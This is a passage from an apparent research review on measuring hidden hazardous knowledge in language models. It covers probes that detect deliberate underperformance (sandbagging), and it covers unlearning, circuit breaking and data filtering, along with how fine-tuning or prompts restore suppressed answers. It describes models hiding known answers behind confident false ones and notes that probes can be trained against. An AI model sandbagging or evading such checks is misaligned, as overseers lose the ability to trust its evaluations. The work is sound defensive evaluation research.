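The abstract gives a range of 85 to 93 percent for every form of concealment, but this range omits the result for the model that imitates a weaker one, arguably the most realistic case. PIR's reading for that model was 63 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 52 to 74 percent. This is still well above the level for unknown questions, but PIR missed more than a third of the hidden answers. Its readings were also high after circuit breaking and much lower after unlearning.

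An auditor can look for sandbagging without an answer key by comparing the option that PIR favors with the one the model chose:

D = highest score among the options − score of the chosen option

A large D suggests that the model recognizes one answer but gives another. The direction for this test comes from the version of the model before sandbagging training. Dingeto calls this version the "base model", although for Gemma-2-9B it was instruction-tuned.

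The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer the model hides scores higher than a randomly chosen question it cannot answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the model with the trigger, D reached 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outputs and 0.517 for one that used only the text. For the password-locked model, the internal detector reached 0.892, the output-based one 0.845, and the two combined 0.929.

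The output-based detector does well when a model gives its false answers with low confidence. In a separate test where the model was instructed to deceive, this detector's AUC for telling false answers from honest ones fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95. Using hidden states therefore has the largest advantage when a model hides what it knows behind confident false answers, though this comparison used only one model.

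A model trained against the probe can defeat it, so these results apply only to models without such training. Sandbagging matters less for base models, because nobody has trained them to do badly on tests. For base models, a probe is more useful for detecting knowledge that the question format fails to bring out.

### Steering and free answers

A direction that predicts the right answer may not affect which answer the model chooses. To test this, Dingeto added the recognition direction to Gemma-2-9B's hidden states at the tokens of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when the added direction was random. At the same tokens, adding the direction that normally favors the option's letter in the output had no effect. The experiment also worked on Phi-4, which chose the wrong option 12.2 percent of the time.

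The recognition direction can therefore influence the answer, and it does more than encode which letter the model is about to write. But on Gemma the intervention failed about four times in five, and another test did not show that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

PIR also works without supplied answer options if the tester can build a list from the model's own samples. For trivia questions, Dingeto sampled answers both normally and with a prompt or trigger meant to bring out the model's full ability. The tester puts each distinct answer after the question and reads the hidden state at the answer's last token. On an honest model, PIR picked the right answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for chance, 54 percent for a method that used only the text, and 56 percent for choosing the model's most frequent answer. These figures cover only questions for which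 the model produced both a right and a wrong answer. If the right answer never appears in the samples, PIR cannot pick it unless the tester adds it, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

On a model trained to sandbag on free answers, PIR found the hidden answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the text-only method. The right answer to a trivia question is often the one most closely related to the question, so the text alone is often enough to find the answer. The highest recognition score among the candidates is better evidence, because it separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.776, which is 0.123 higher than a detector based on behavior.

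### What else a probe could be reading

Because a probe is a trained model, it could learn facts from its labels. A probe trained on a question about the capital of Australia could later pick Canberra even if the language model had never learned the fact. Both main studies therefore tested their probes on questions left out of training. Gekhman and colleagues also removed less obvious overlaps between training and test questions, such as a person who is the subject of one marriage question and the answer to another.

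Dingeto's probe has even less opportunity to learn facts, since the ten questions it is fitted on cannot supply the answers to hundreds of others. A direction fitted on MMLU identified 80.3 percent of the right answers to WMDP questions. Such transfer is useful for hazardous subjects because the tester can fit the probe entirely on harmless questions.

Random labels provide another check. If a probe can predict them almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the language model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports this test for a more complex probe that combines hidden states from many tokens to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The probe was right 88.0 percent of the time with real labels and 28.2 percent with random ones. A linear probe on the same task reached only 31.9 percent, even though the hidden states contained the information, so a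 failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks an answer.

Clues in the text are harder to rule out. In the bus example, a rule that ranks answers higher if they share a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right, because both right answers contain "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with the model's output probabilities, which does not show how well the answers could be ranked from the text alone.

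Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how strong such clues can be. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and used probes to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, did at least as well as the probes. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the text features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers to the factual questions in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer clues, so the problem is probably smaller there. Measuring how much smaller would require a text-only baseline.

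Dingeto ran such a baseline. On the MMLU questions that the model with the trigger answered wrongly on purpose, PIR found 82 percent of the right answers with a direction fitted on the earlier version, compared with 30 percent from the text alone. The comparison with unknown questions would not have been enough by itself, because a model may count as knowing a question when the options give the answer away, so known questions could contain more clues than unknown ones. This is a particular concern for WMDP, where many options give the answer away.

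A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give. With two options, a probe trained on a lying model can find the right answer by detecting the one the model chose and picking the other. A probe of this kind scored 98.5 percent in Dingeto's tests and fell to chance when fitted on honest answers and tested on dishonest ones. PIR passed the same test and also used questions with more than two options, where knowing which wrong answer the model chose does not reveal the right one.

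A probe may instead detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's hidden states usually did about as well, because the models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80 percent of the factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 percent for facts and none for mathematics.

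This is a serious objection to probes that predict whether a model will succeed, but it matters much less for K or PIR. Both compare answers to the same question, and a question's difficulty can't favor one answer over another.

### Knowledge that is already in the output probabilities

Some knowledge that seems hidden can be read from a model's output probabilities, without a probe. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone reached 0.887. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but the model's bias toward yes was so strong that its answer never changed. Moving the cutoff between yes and no raised its accuracy from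 50 to 81 percent.

For Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008. The base version of the smallest model also had the bias toward yes, so assistant training did not cause it. The 4-billion-parameter base model had almost no such bias. These were logic problems, so the results may not apply to factual recall. But comparing probabilities takes little compute, and a tester should do it before concluding that a base model's knowledge is visible only in its hidden states.

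The same bias toward calling everything correct cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. It raises the scores of all the answers together, so their order stays the same and K does not change. Biases that differ between answers, such as a preference for common names, can still lower K for an output-based score.

### Earlier truth probes

Most earlier work tried to separate true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives early examples from 2023, including a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on labeled statements and a method by Burns and colleagues that needed no labels. Marks and Tegmark later found that a single direction in a model's activations could separate true from false statements across several topics.

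Burns and colleagues relied on logical consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But many features besides truth also take opposite values for the two. Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a method may find whichever feature is most prominent in the text, which might not be knowledge.

Dingeto's main method avoids this problem by using known answers. A version without labels looks for the direction along which the options to a question differ most. It scored 81.2 percent on MMLU, against 82.5 for the main method. But Dingeto still used labels to choose among several candidate directions, so this version does not fully answer the objection.

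Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes also had problems. Levinstein and Herrmann found that they failed on negated statements, and Poulis and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly, but it got negated statements almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds of statement. A tester who chose an early layer for its high accuracy would have measured a mixture of truth and sentence form.

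Other failures depend on why the model says something false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but was close to chance at detecting when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together, including these changed answers, did well on every one. So there is a direction that covers them all, but a probe trained only on ordinary facts may miss it.

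### Wording, framing and base models

A model's hidden states depend on the wording of its input, so a probe does not necessarily measure knowledge independently of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, translating them into French and Spanish, negating them, or reordering their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested new probes on each version, so the results do not merely reflect the failure of probes trained on normal sentences to transfer.

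The less a statement resembled the models' likely training text, as measured by how well the model predicted it, the worse the probes separated true from false. This happened across four model families, and also on questions that a model had answered correctly in the ordinary test. A probe can therefore miss a fact that the model can state.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple statements, the decline was less steep for the two kinds of probe (standardized slopes of −0.43 and −0.46) than for P(True) (−0.64). This is modest evidence that hidden states are less sensitive to wording than outputs are. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that context sentences with no bearing on a statement's truth also shifted its position along the directions that probes had found.

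These results suggest that a probe, like the other tests, could give a higher score to a model whose training text resembled the test statements. Haller and colleagues changed the test statements but not the training text, so their study does not show how large this effect would be.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on tens of thousands of generated academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents that presented a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. If the claim was fairly plausible, the model's internal representation of it often came to resemble that of a genuine fact. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, remained distinguishable from genuine facts.

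Truth probes can therefore detect what a model has absorbed from documents, whether or not it is correct. But they measure whether the model treats a statement as true, which is not quite the same as whether it has learned the statement. A model trained on a claim only through articles that call it a myth could know the claim in detail and still represent it as false. Rewritten training text should cause this problem only if it casts doubt on the facts, rather than just warning against their use.

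The evidence from base models is better for truth probes than for PIR or *Inside-Out*. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted truth directions on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with four worked examples in the prompt. They left each of six sets of statements out of the fitting in turn, and the probes' accuracy on the omitted set ranged from 77 to 97 percent. On the instruction-tuned version, the accuracy of these directions differed by less than 4 percentage points from that of directions fitted on that version. Assistant training seems to leave this kind of truth direction mostly intact, although Ying and colleagues found that it moves the representation of answers that flatter the user further from other kinds of truth.

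A direction fitted on one version of a model can still become less reliable on another. As a precaution, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted truth probes on an unmodified model and checked them on statements left out of the fitting before applying the same fixed probes to fine-tuned versions. Reusing the probes works because all the versions descend from one model. Two models trained separately from scratch represent information differently, so each needs its own probe, and a difference between their readings could come from the probes as well as from the models' knowledge.

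These results don't show that PIR works on base models. Dingeto is the paper's only author, and many of its results, including most of those on trained sandbagging, come from a single training run of an instruction-tuned model. PIR also needs questions that the model answers correctly however the options are ordered. A small base model may answer few questions this reliably, since some base models score close to chance when they have to choose a letter, even on material they handle well in other formats. A tester would first have to show that the probe finds answers the base model demonstrably knows, and that it scores near chance on facts that cannot have been in the training text.

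## Checking whether a low score means the knowledge is absent

A model can score at chance on WMDP because it never learned the facts, or because a safeguard keeps it from using facts that its weights still hold. One way to tell which is to train the model further on unrelated text and test it again. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, scores rose quickly in models with circuit breaking and stayed low in models trained on filtered text, although both had started with similarly low scores. Internal probes can't reliably show that the knowledge is absent, because a probe can find almost nothing in a model that has undergone unlearning but later regains most of its score.

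### Different tests of the same safeguard

Circuit breaking and filtering seem to leave a model with about the same knowledge if we look only at WMDP scores, since each method does slightly better than the other in one of the two formats.

Dingeto's probe, PIR, looks for the answer option that a model recognizes internally, and its results suggest that a low score doesn't always mean the knowledge is absent. In a circuit-broken version of Gemma-2-9B, PIR found the right option on 90 percent of the known questions that the model answered wrongly (95 percent interval, 85 to 93 percent), compared with about 30 percent of unknown questions. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim of circuit breaking as erasing all the information about harmful material that a linear readout could find, but it clearly did not do so in this model.

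A detector that used only the model's output probabilities also separated hidden answers from unknown ones, with an AUC of 0.860. The internal detector's AUC was 0.848, and combining the two raised it to 0.899. A tester without access to hidden states could therefore also have suspected that the model knew more than its score indicated.

The comparison with filtering is indirect because Dingeto tested a Gemma model that other researchers had built to study sandbagging, not the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Circuit breaking may have left those models with less information that can be read out.

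Unlearning had almost the opposite effect on the probe. These are its recognition rates on WMDP questions before and after two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, in percent. A dash means that the paper gives no figure:

| Model | Method | Before | After | Unknown questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 85 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 85 | 36 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 85 | 38 | 35 |
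| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 91 | 46 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 91 | 51 | – |

For Gemma, the interval around the 39 percent runs from 30 to 49, which is compatible with either no remaining knowledge or a modest amount. Dingeto calls the drop for NPO on Zephyr partial. The Qwen and Zephyr models came from other researchers and had lost more than the intended subject, so they are weaker evidence that the method removes specific knowledge.

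Even Dingeto's models lost some knowledge of neighboring subjects. When RMU targeted only cybersecurity, the reading for that subject fell to 34 percent, below the 42 percent for unknown questions. But the readings for biology and chemistry also fell, from 91 to 68 percent and from 76 to 51 percent. Both subjects stayed readable, so RMU mainly affected its target.

Tests that use only a model's output can disagree about unlearning too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, measured how easily a short addition to the prompt could bring out the right answers to WMDP questions in Zephyr-7B. Unlearning with RMU or NPO made this slightly harder when the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and much harder when it had to be the most probable of all possible tokens. When the model had to write out the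 answer, RMU made success less likely than in the original model, but NPO tended to make it more likely.

### Further training on unrelated text

Suppose a model fails every question about the capital of Australia, then starts to answer "Canberra" after someone trains it on bread recipes. The recipes did not contain the fact, so the model's weights must have held it already, and the extra training only removed whatever was blocking it.

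O'Brien and colleagues applied this reasoning to biology by training their models further on general text unrelated to biothreats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and scores on the proxy questions rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models also serve as a control. If the general text had taught some of the facts, or had made the models better at quizzes, the filtered models should have improved too. They did not, so the rise in the circuit-broken models' scores is good evidence that those models had already stored the knowledge.

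The same thing happens after unlearning. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied RMU and another method, LLMU, to two chat models and then trained the results on general web text. LLMU trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly while keeping its behavior on other text close to the original. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions, in percent:

| Model | Method | Original | After unlearning | Same, answered questions only | After unrelated text |
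| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

All four models recovered to within a point of the original score or slightly above it. The low scores in the middle of the table have different causes, but they fall below the 25 percent that guessing would give because the unlearned models often gave no usable answer. Dividing the overall accuracy by the accuracy on answered questions shows that Llama answered about 5 percent of the questions after LLMU and 37 percent after RMU.

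When the LLMU models did answer, they were right almost as often as the originals, or more often. Much of their recovery was probably a return to answering at all. The RMU models were much closer to guessing even on the questions they answered, so in their case the unrelated text seems to have restored access to the facts themselves. (The answered questions were not a random sample, so this comparison is rough.)

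An unchanged score after unrelated training is weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a rise is that the model had it. Some other kind of training might have brought out knowledge that general text did not, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attempts like theirs can only set a lower limit on what someone could extract. For the filtered models, another reason to think the knowledge is missing is that filtering kept most of the relevant documents out of their training text.

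### Why relevant text is harder to interpret

If someone trains a model on biology papers and its biology score rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned new facts from the papers. Testers have often tried to tell which happened from how fast the score rises, assuming that a model relearns a fact faster than it learns a new one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that the speed is hard to interpret because nobody knows how fast a model that lacked the facts would have learned them. Some safeguards are also designed to slow down later training, which would make stored knowledge look absent.

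A model trained from scratch on filtered text comes close to a baseline that lacks the knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues used their filtered models this way. Those models withstood fine-tuning on biothreat-related text more than ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards applied after pretraining. However, few developers can afford to train a second model just for this comparison.

Deeb and Roger looked for another way to avoid reteaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed this fact, the model's weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the right answer been 1949. In the notation of information theory:

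I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so a value of zero means that no method could recover the answer from the weights.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so they estimated it with facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts in a set, trained the model again on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event should not teach the year of another, but it might undo a block that covers both. Their measure is:

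recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This rate is somewhat inflated because it doesn't subtract correct guesses, but most of the knowledge came back even after correcting for them. If the original model scores 70 percent on four-option questions, a model that recovered nothing would still score 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 61.6 percent, or 81 percent of the original's accuracy above chance.

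This check works only if the facts are independent of each other. Several questions in WMDP can rely on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap.

Feng and colleagues show how overlap between training and test questions can mislead. They used TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors. The small model Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known any of these facts. Yet training it on some of the TOFU questions significantly raised its accuracy on others it had not seen. The likely cause is that the questions share patterns that give away some of the answers. If the model had been trained to forget these facts, a tester might have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

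Under the proposed principle of "minimal information injection", a test should add as little information as possible to the model it measures. Its proponents also recommend that testers state how much their method could have added. Unrelated text meets the principle fairly well. Text on the same subject can meet it only if the tester shows that a model without the knowledge gains nothing from it.

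The answer format also affects the result. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models further and scored WMDP by answer letters, accuracy tended to return to its original level. On a cloze test, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. The models may have regained the ability to pick an option without regaining the fact, or the cloze format may have been too hard to show the recovery.

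A result from the filtered models at least partly supports the former explanation. O'Brien and colleagues directly altered the models' hidden states to push them toward right answers. This was surprisingly effective on questions with lettered options but not in the cloze format. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A score that recovers only on questions with lettered options is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the facts.

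### Removable experts and ordinary later training

Developers and users routinely train open models further, so the score right after unlearning may not last. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tracked WMDP accuracy through such training in mixture-of-experts models. Most layers in these models contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

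REX adds new experts to a model, concentrates hazardous knowledge in them, and removes them before release. A light application of RMU then suppresses what is left in the rest of the model. The researchers tested how long this and other safeguards last by training each model on ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed.

The table gives the percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after the later training. Gradient difference is an unlearning method that worsens a model's predictions on unwanted text while training it normally on other text.

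| Safeguard | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 | 66.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 77.4 |
| REX, experts removed after the later training | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| REX, experts removed before it | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |

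On Gemma 4, RMU and gradient difference started with lower scores than REX but ended with much higher ones, so comparing the methods right after unlearning would have ranked them in the wrong order. Jin and colleagues conclude that a score taken at that point measures how deeply a method has suppressed the knowledge, but not whether the knowledge will return.

They also calculate how much of the original reduction survives:

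share kept = (original score − score after later training) / (original score − score before it)

For RMU, this share is 13 percent on Qwen3.5, 3 percent on Intern-S2 and 36 percent on Gemma 4. REX with late removal does much better, at 80, 53 and 83 percent on the same three models, but the REX version of Intern-S2 still gained 25 points.

The main comparison favors REX. Its removable experts stayed in the model during the later training, where they could absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brought back, and the researchers removed them afterward. The public model comes without these experts, so someone who downloads it would train it without them. The last row of the table is closer to that situation, and it shows scores rising by 22 to 35 points.

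That row also gives a rough idea of how much knowledge REX removed rather than hid. After the researchers removed the experts but before they applied RMU, accuracy was 62.9 percent on Qwen3.5 and 64.3 percent on Intern-S2. RMU lowered it to 32.4 and 29.6 percent, and later training raised it to 63.0 and 64.6 percent, almost exactly where it had been. It looks as if removing the experts permanently removed about 20 points' worth of knowledge, while RMU only hid the rest. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, because its accuracy fell from 70.2 to 33.6 percent and recovered only to 55.7 percent.

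Putting the removed experts back into the Qwen3.5 model, with no further training, raised its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, which is unusually direct evidence that the knowledge was in those experts. Removing the same number of ordinary experts from an earlier version of Intern-S2 left that model's score almost unchanged.

In cybersecurity, the rebounds were smaller. RMU models ended between 35.7 and 51.2 percent, and REX models with late removal ended between 27.3 and 34.0 percent. On Gemma 4, REX finished 1.7 points below RMU, a gap that sampling error alone could explain.

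### The conflict between the probe and later training

Dingeto's probe found almost nothing in models after RMU, and the paper's abstract describes the knowledge as removed by unlearning. In the other studies, further training after RMU brought back much of the knowledge, even when the training text was unrelated to it. Both results can be right about what they measure, but they can't both measure what the weights hold.

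The conflict is clearest for Zephyr-7B. Doshi and Stickland tested the RMU version that WMDP's developers had published, and Dingeto probably used the same one. The probe's reading on biology questions fell from 91 to 46 percent after unlearning. Yet unrelated web text restored the model's accuracy from 14.6 to 65.7 percent, almost its original level.

The most likely explanation is that a probe reads hidden states, while facts are stored in weights. RMU pushes the hidden states for an unwanted subject toward a random direction, usually by changing only a few layers, so the probe's input is mostly noise. The weights in the other layers are unchanged, and later training may only have to undo the scrambling. Deeb and Roger warned in 2024 that linear probes are not powerful enough to detect information in the weights, and gave the low accuracy of probes on RMU models as an example.

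Dingeto makes a narrower claim in the body of the paper than in the abstract. Knowledge counts as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. By this definition, knowledge that returns only through further training still counts as erased, and Dingeto does not dispute that such training can restore some of it.

Even the narrower claim may not hold for every RMU model. Deeb and Roger point to earlier work in which hand-written prompts got hazardous answers out of RMU models without changing any weights. If the probe gives those models a low score, it has missed knowledge that a determined user could reach.

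A high reading is therefore more informative than a low one. The 90 percent in the circuit-broken model is strong evidence that it still had the answers, because chance and clues in the options could not produce such a figure. A reading near the level for unknown questions shows only that this probe can't detect the answers in the hidden states. Dingeto also acknowledges that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had, and that the cleanest result on unlearning comes from a single RMU run.

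For someone checking a developer's claim, this matters most when the model's weights are released. Anyone can then train the model further, so a low score is weak evidence of what it will know afterwards. If users can reach the model only through the developer's own service and cannot train it, the narrower sense of "erased" may be enough.

### Testing with and without a source passage

A filtered model might also score low because it can't understand the questions or work with the relevant terms at all. Its training text lacked most documents on a whole subject. It would then fail even on facts it had picked up elsewhere.

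O'Brien and colleagues checked this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The researchers told it to make each question hard for a non-expert who had only the question, but trivial for the same person with the abstract. The models took the test both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

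Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract. The filtered models could evidently follow the questions and use the facts once they had them, so a lack of facts best explains their low closed-book scores. The earlier check supports this explanation, because extra practice with multiple-choice questions did not narrow the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

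Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did badly even when they were given an abstract containing the answer. Missing facts can't explain this, so circuit breaking must have interfered with how the models processed the subject. A low closed-book score from a circuit-broken model is therefore poor evidence about its stored knowledge, because the model would probably have scored low whether or not it knew the facts.

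The visible answer options matter less here than in WMDP. Any shortcut in the options is available with and without the abstract, so it cannot by itself explain why the same model does better with the abstract. However, the test requires little skill in using information. Finding a stated answer in an abstract is mostly reading comprehension, and a model can do it by matching words in the question to words in the text. Success on the test does not show that a filtered model with a search tool could combine facts from several papers as well as a model that had learned the subject in pretraining.

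## Comparing models trained on deleted and on rewritten text

No published study seems to have deleted a set of hazardous documents for one model, rewritten the same documents for an otherwise identical model, and scored both on WMDP or a similar test. So we don't yet know whether rewriting preserves hazardous knowledge that deletion removes. Models trained on rewritten text comply with fewer harmful requests, but that finding is about their behavior rather than their knowledge. The closest evidence about knowledge comes from general trivia scores, tests of invented claims in documents that deny them, and an attempt to teach models false biology.

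### Deletion and rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*

Maini and colleagues trained several models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. One model got raw web text, a second got only the texts with a harm score of 0, and a third got those texts plus rewritten versions of the texts that scored 1 to 3. Other models also got refusal dialogues and moral lessons made from the most harmful texts. The second and third models are the closest that published work comes to comparing deletion with rewriting.

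The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training of this kind tends to wear away a model's refusals, and counted how often it went along with harmful requests. They tested general ability separately. These are the results, in percent:

| Training text | Harmful requests it went along with | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of nine general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
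| Raw web text | 38.8 | 35.2 | 27.4 | 42.8 |
| Harmless text only | 43.8 | 34.6 | 27.1 | 42.7 |
| Harmless and rewritten text | 33.6 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 43.5 |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 42.9 |

Rewriting did about 10 points better than deletion on behavior. The refusals and moral lessons, which are not designed to preserve a document's information in the same way, lowered the rate by another 13.6 points.

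TriviaQA is the most relevant of the general tests, since the model has to write a short factual answer without seeing any options. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on harmless text risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but their scores show little sign of one. The TriviaQA score fell by 0.6 points with deletion and by another 1.6 when the rewritten text was added. This is weak evidence about hazardous facts in either direction, because trivia questions rarely cover the subjects that a harm classifier flags. A model could lose most of what it knew about poisons with little change in its score.

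The multiple-choice scores are even less informative. MMLU has four options per question, and all four models scored within 4 points of the 25 percent expected from guessing. CommonsenseQA has five options, and the models scored between 18.8 and 20.9 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Models that do this badly on everyday questions with lettered options would probably also score near 25 percent on WMDP questions in that format, whatever biology they had learned.

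The model that Maini and colleagues released has the same limitation. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that its assistant version scored 26.56 percent on MMLU. SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 49.55 percent after similar assistant training. They suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general ability. The table above suggests a different cause, because the model trained on raw web text scored only 27.4 percent without any safety measures. SmolLM2 probably did better because its developers trained it on far more text, so it is a poor control for the effects of rewriting. A higher WMDP score for SmolLM2 would not show that rewriting had removed anything.

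### Trivia scores that point the other way

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used models of the same size and the same sources of text. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The mixture with rewrites and refusals came in from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never, and until then the models read only harmless text. These are their TriviaQA scores, in percent, with the average of the other six tests in the study:

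| When the safety data entered training | TriviaQA | Average of the other six tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| After 20 percent | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| After 60 percent | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| Never (harmless text only) | 6.0 | 41.1 |

The model trained on rewritten text from the start answered more than twice as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the model trained only on harmless text. TriviaQA has thousands of questions, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The result looks like good evidence that rewriting keeps facts in the training text that deletion would remove.

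That reading is doubtful for several reasons. In *Safety Pretraining*, the harmless-only model was slightly ahead of the model with rewrites. It also scored 34.6 percent on TriviaQA, while the corresponding model in the timing study scored 6.0 percent. On the six other tests, the two harmless-only models are within 4 points of each other. If the later model had known so much less, it should have scored clearly lower on at least one of those tests. More likely, the two teams ran TriviaQA differently, for example with a different number of worked examples in the prompt.

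The prompt could also explain the gap within the timing study. Without worked examples, a base model has to infer that it should give a short answer and stop. Some of the rewritten texts, including all the refusal dialogues, are question-and-answer conversations, so models trained on them might be better at recognizing a question without knowing more answers. Counting off-topic replies separately from wrong ones would help to settle this.

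The amount of rewritten text does not fit the knowledge explanation very well either. The model that switched after 60 percent of training was trained on about 240 billion tokens of the new mixture, yet it did no better on TriviaQA than the model that never switched. The study calls early safety data "mildly beneficial" on average, but this benefit comes almost entirely from TriviaQA, and on the other six tests the models at the two extremes differ by 0.2 points.

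One version of the training mixture also contained harmful originals marked with a warning token. If the trivia scores come from a model trained on that version, the model could have learned the extra facts from the originals rather than the rewrites.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to separate harmless from harmful web text. The probes separated the two more cleanly when safety data entered training earlier, especially with the warning tokens. But these probes detect the type of text, which a model can recognize without knowing the facts in it.

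### Why fewer harmful answers do not show missing facts

The deletion result in *Safety Pretraining* is the best argument against using compliance as a measure of knowledge. Training only on harmless text should have left the model with fewer hazardous facts, or at most the same number, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. In the timing study, the base model trained only on harmless text was also the least safe under ordinary sampling, although it had seen the least about harmful subjects.

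A model can comply with a request without having learned anything useful. If asked for a bakery's secret recipe, it might invent one, and a grader that checks for willingness to answer would count this as compliance. The same grader would count a model that had learned the recipe as safe if it declined to share it.

In another example, from Shang and colleagues, SmolLM2 went along with an average of 2.58 percent of harmful requests across four tests after assistant training, and 14.16 percent after one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. The problems did not teach the model anything hazardous, so the increase must come from a greater willingness to comply. For the model trained on rewritten text, the rate rose only from 0.16 to 0.80 percent. That model may keep refusing more reliably after further training, or it may have less harmful information to give, and counting harmful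 answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, the baseline and a version trained on filtered text. They used several kinds of attack, including fine-tuning on 3,900 examples and prompts that contained examples of harmful compliance. GPT-4o graded the models' responses to 250 other harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline and substantially more vulnerable to the prompts with examples.

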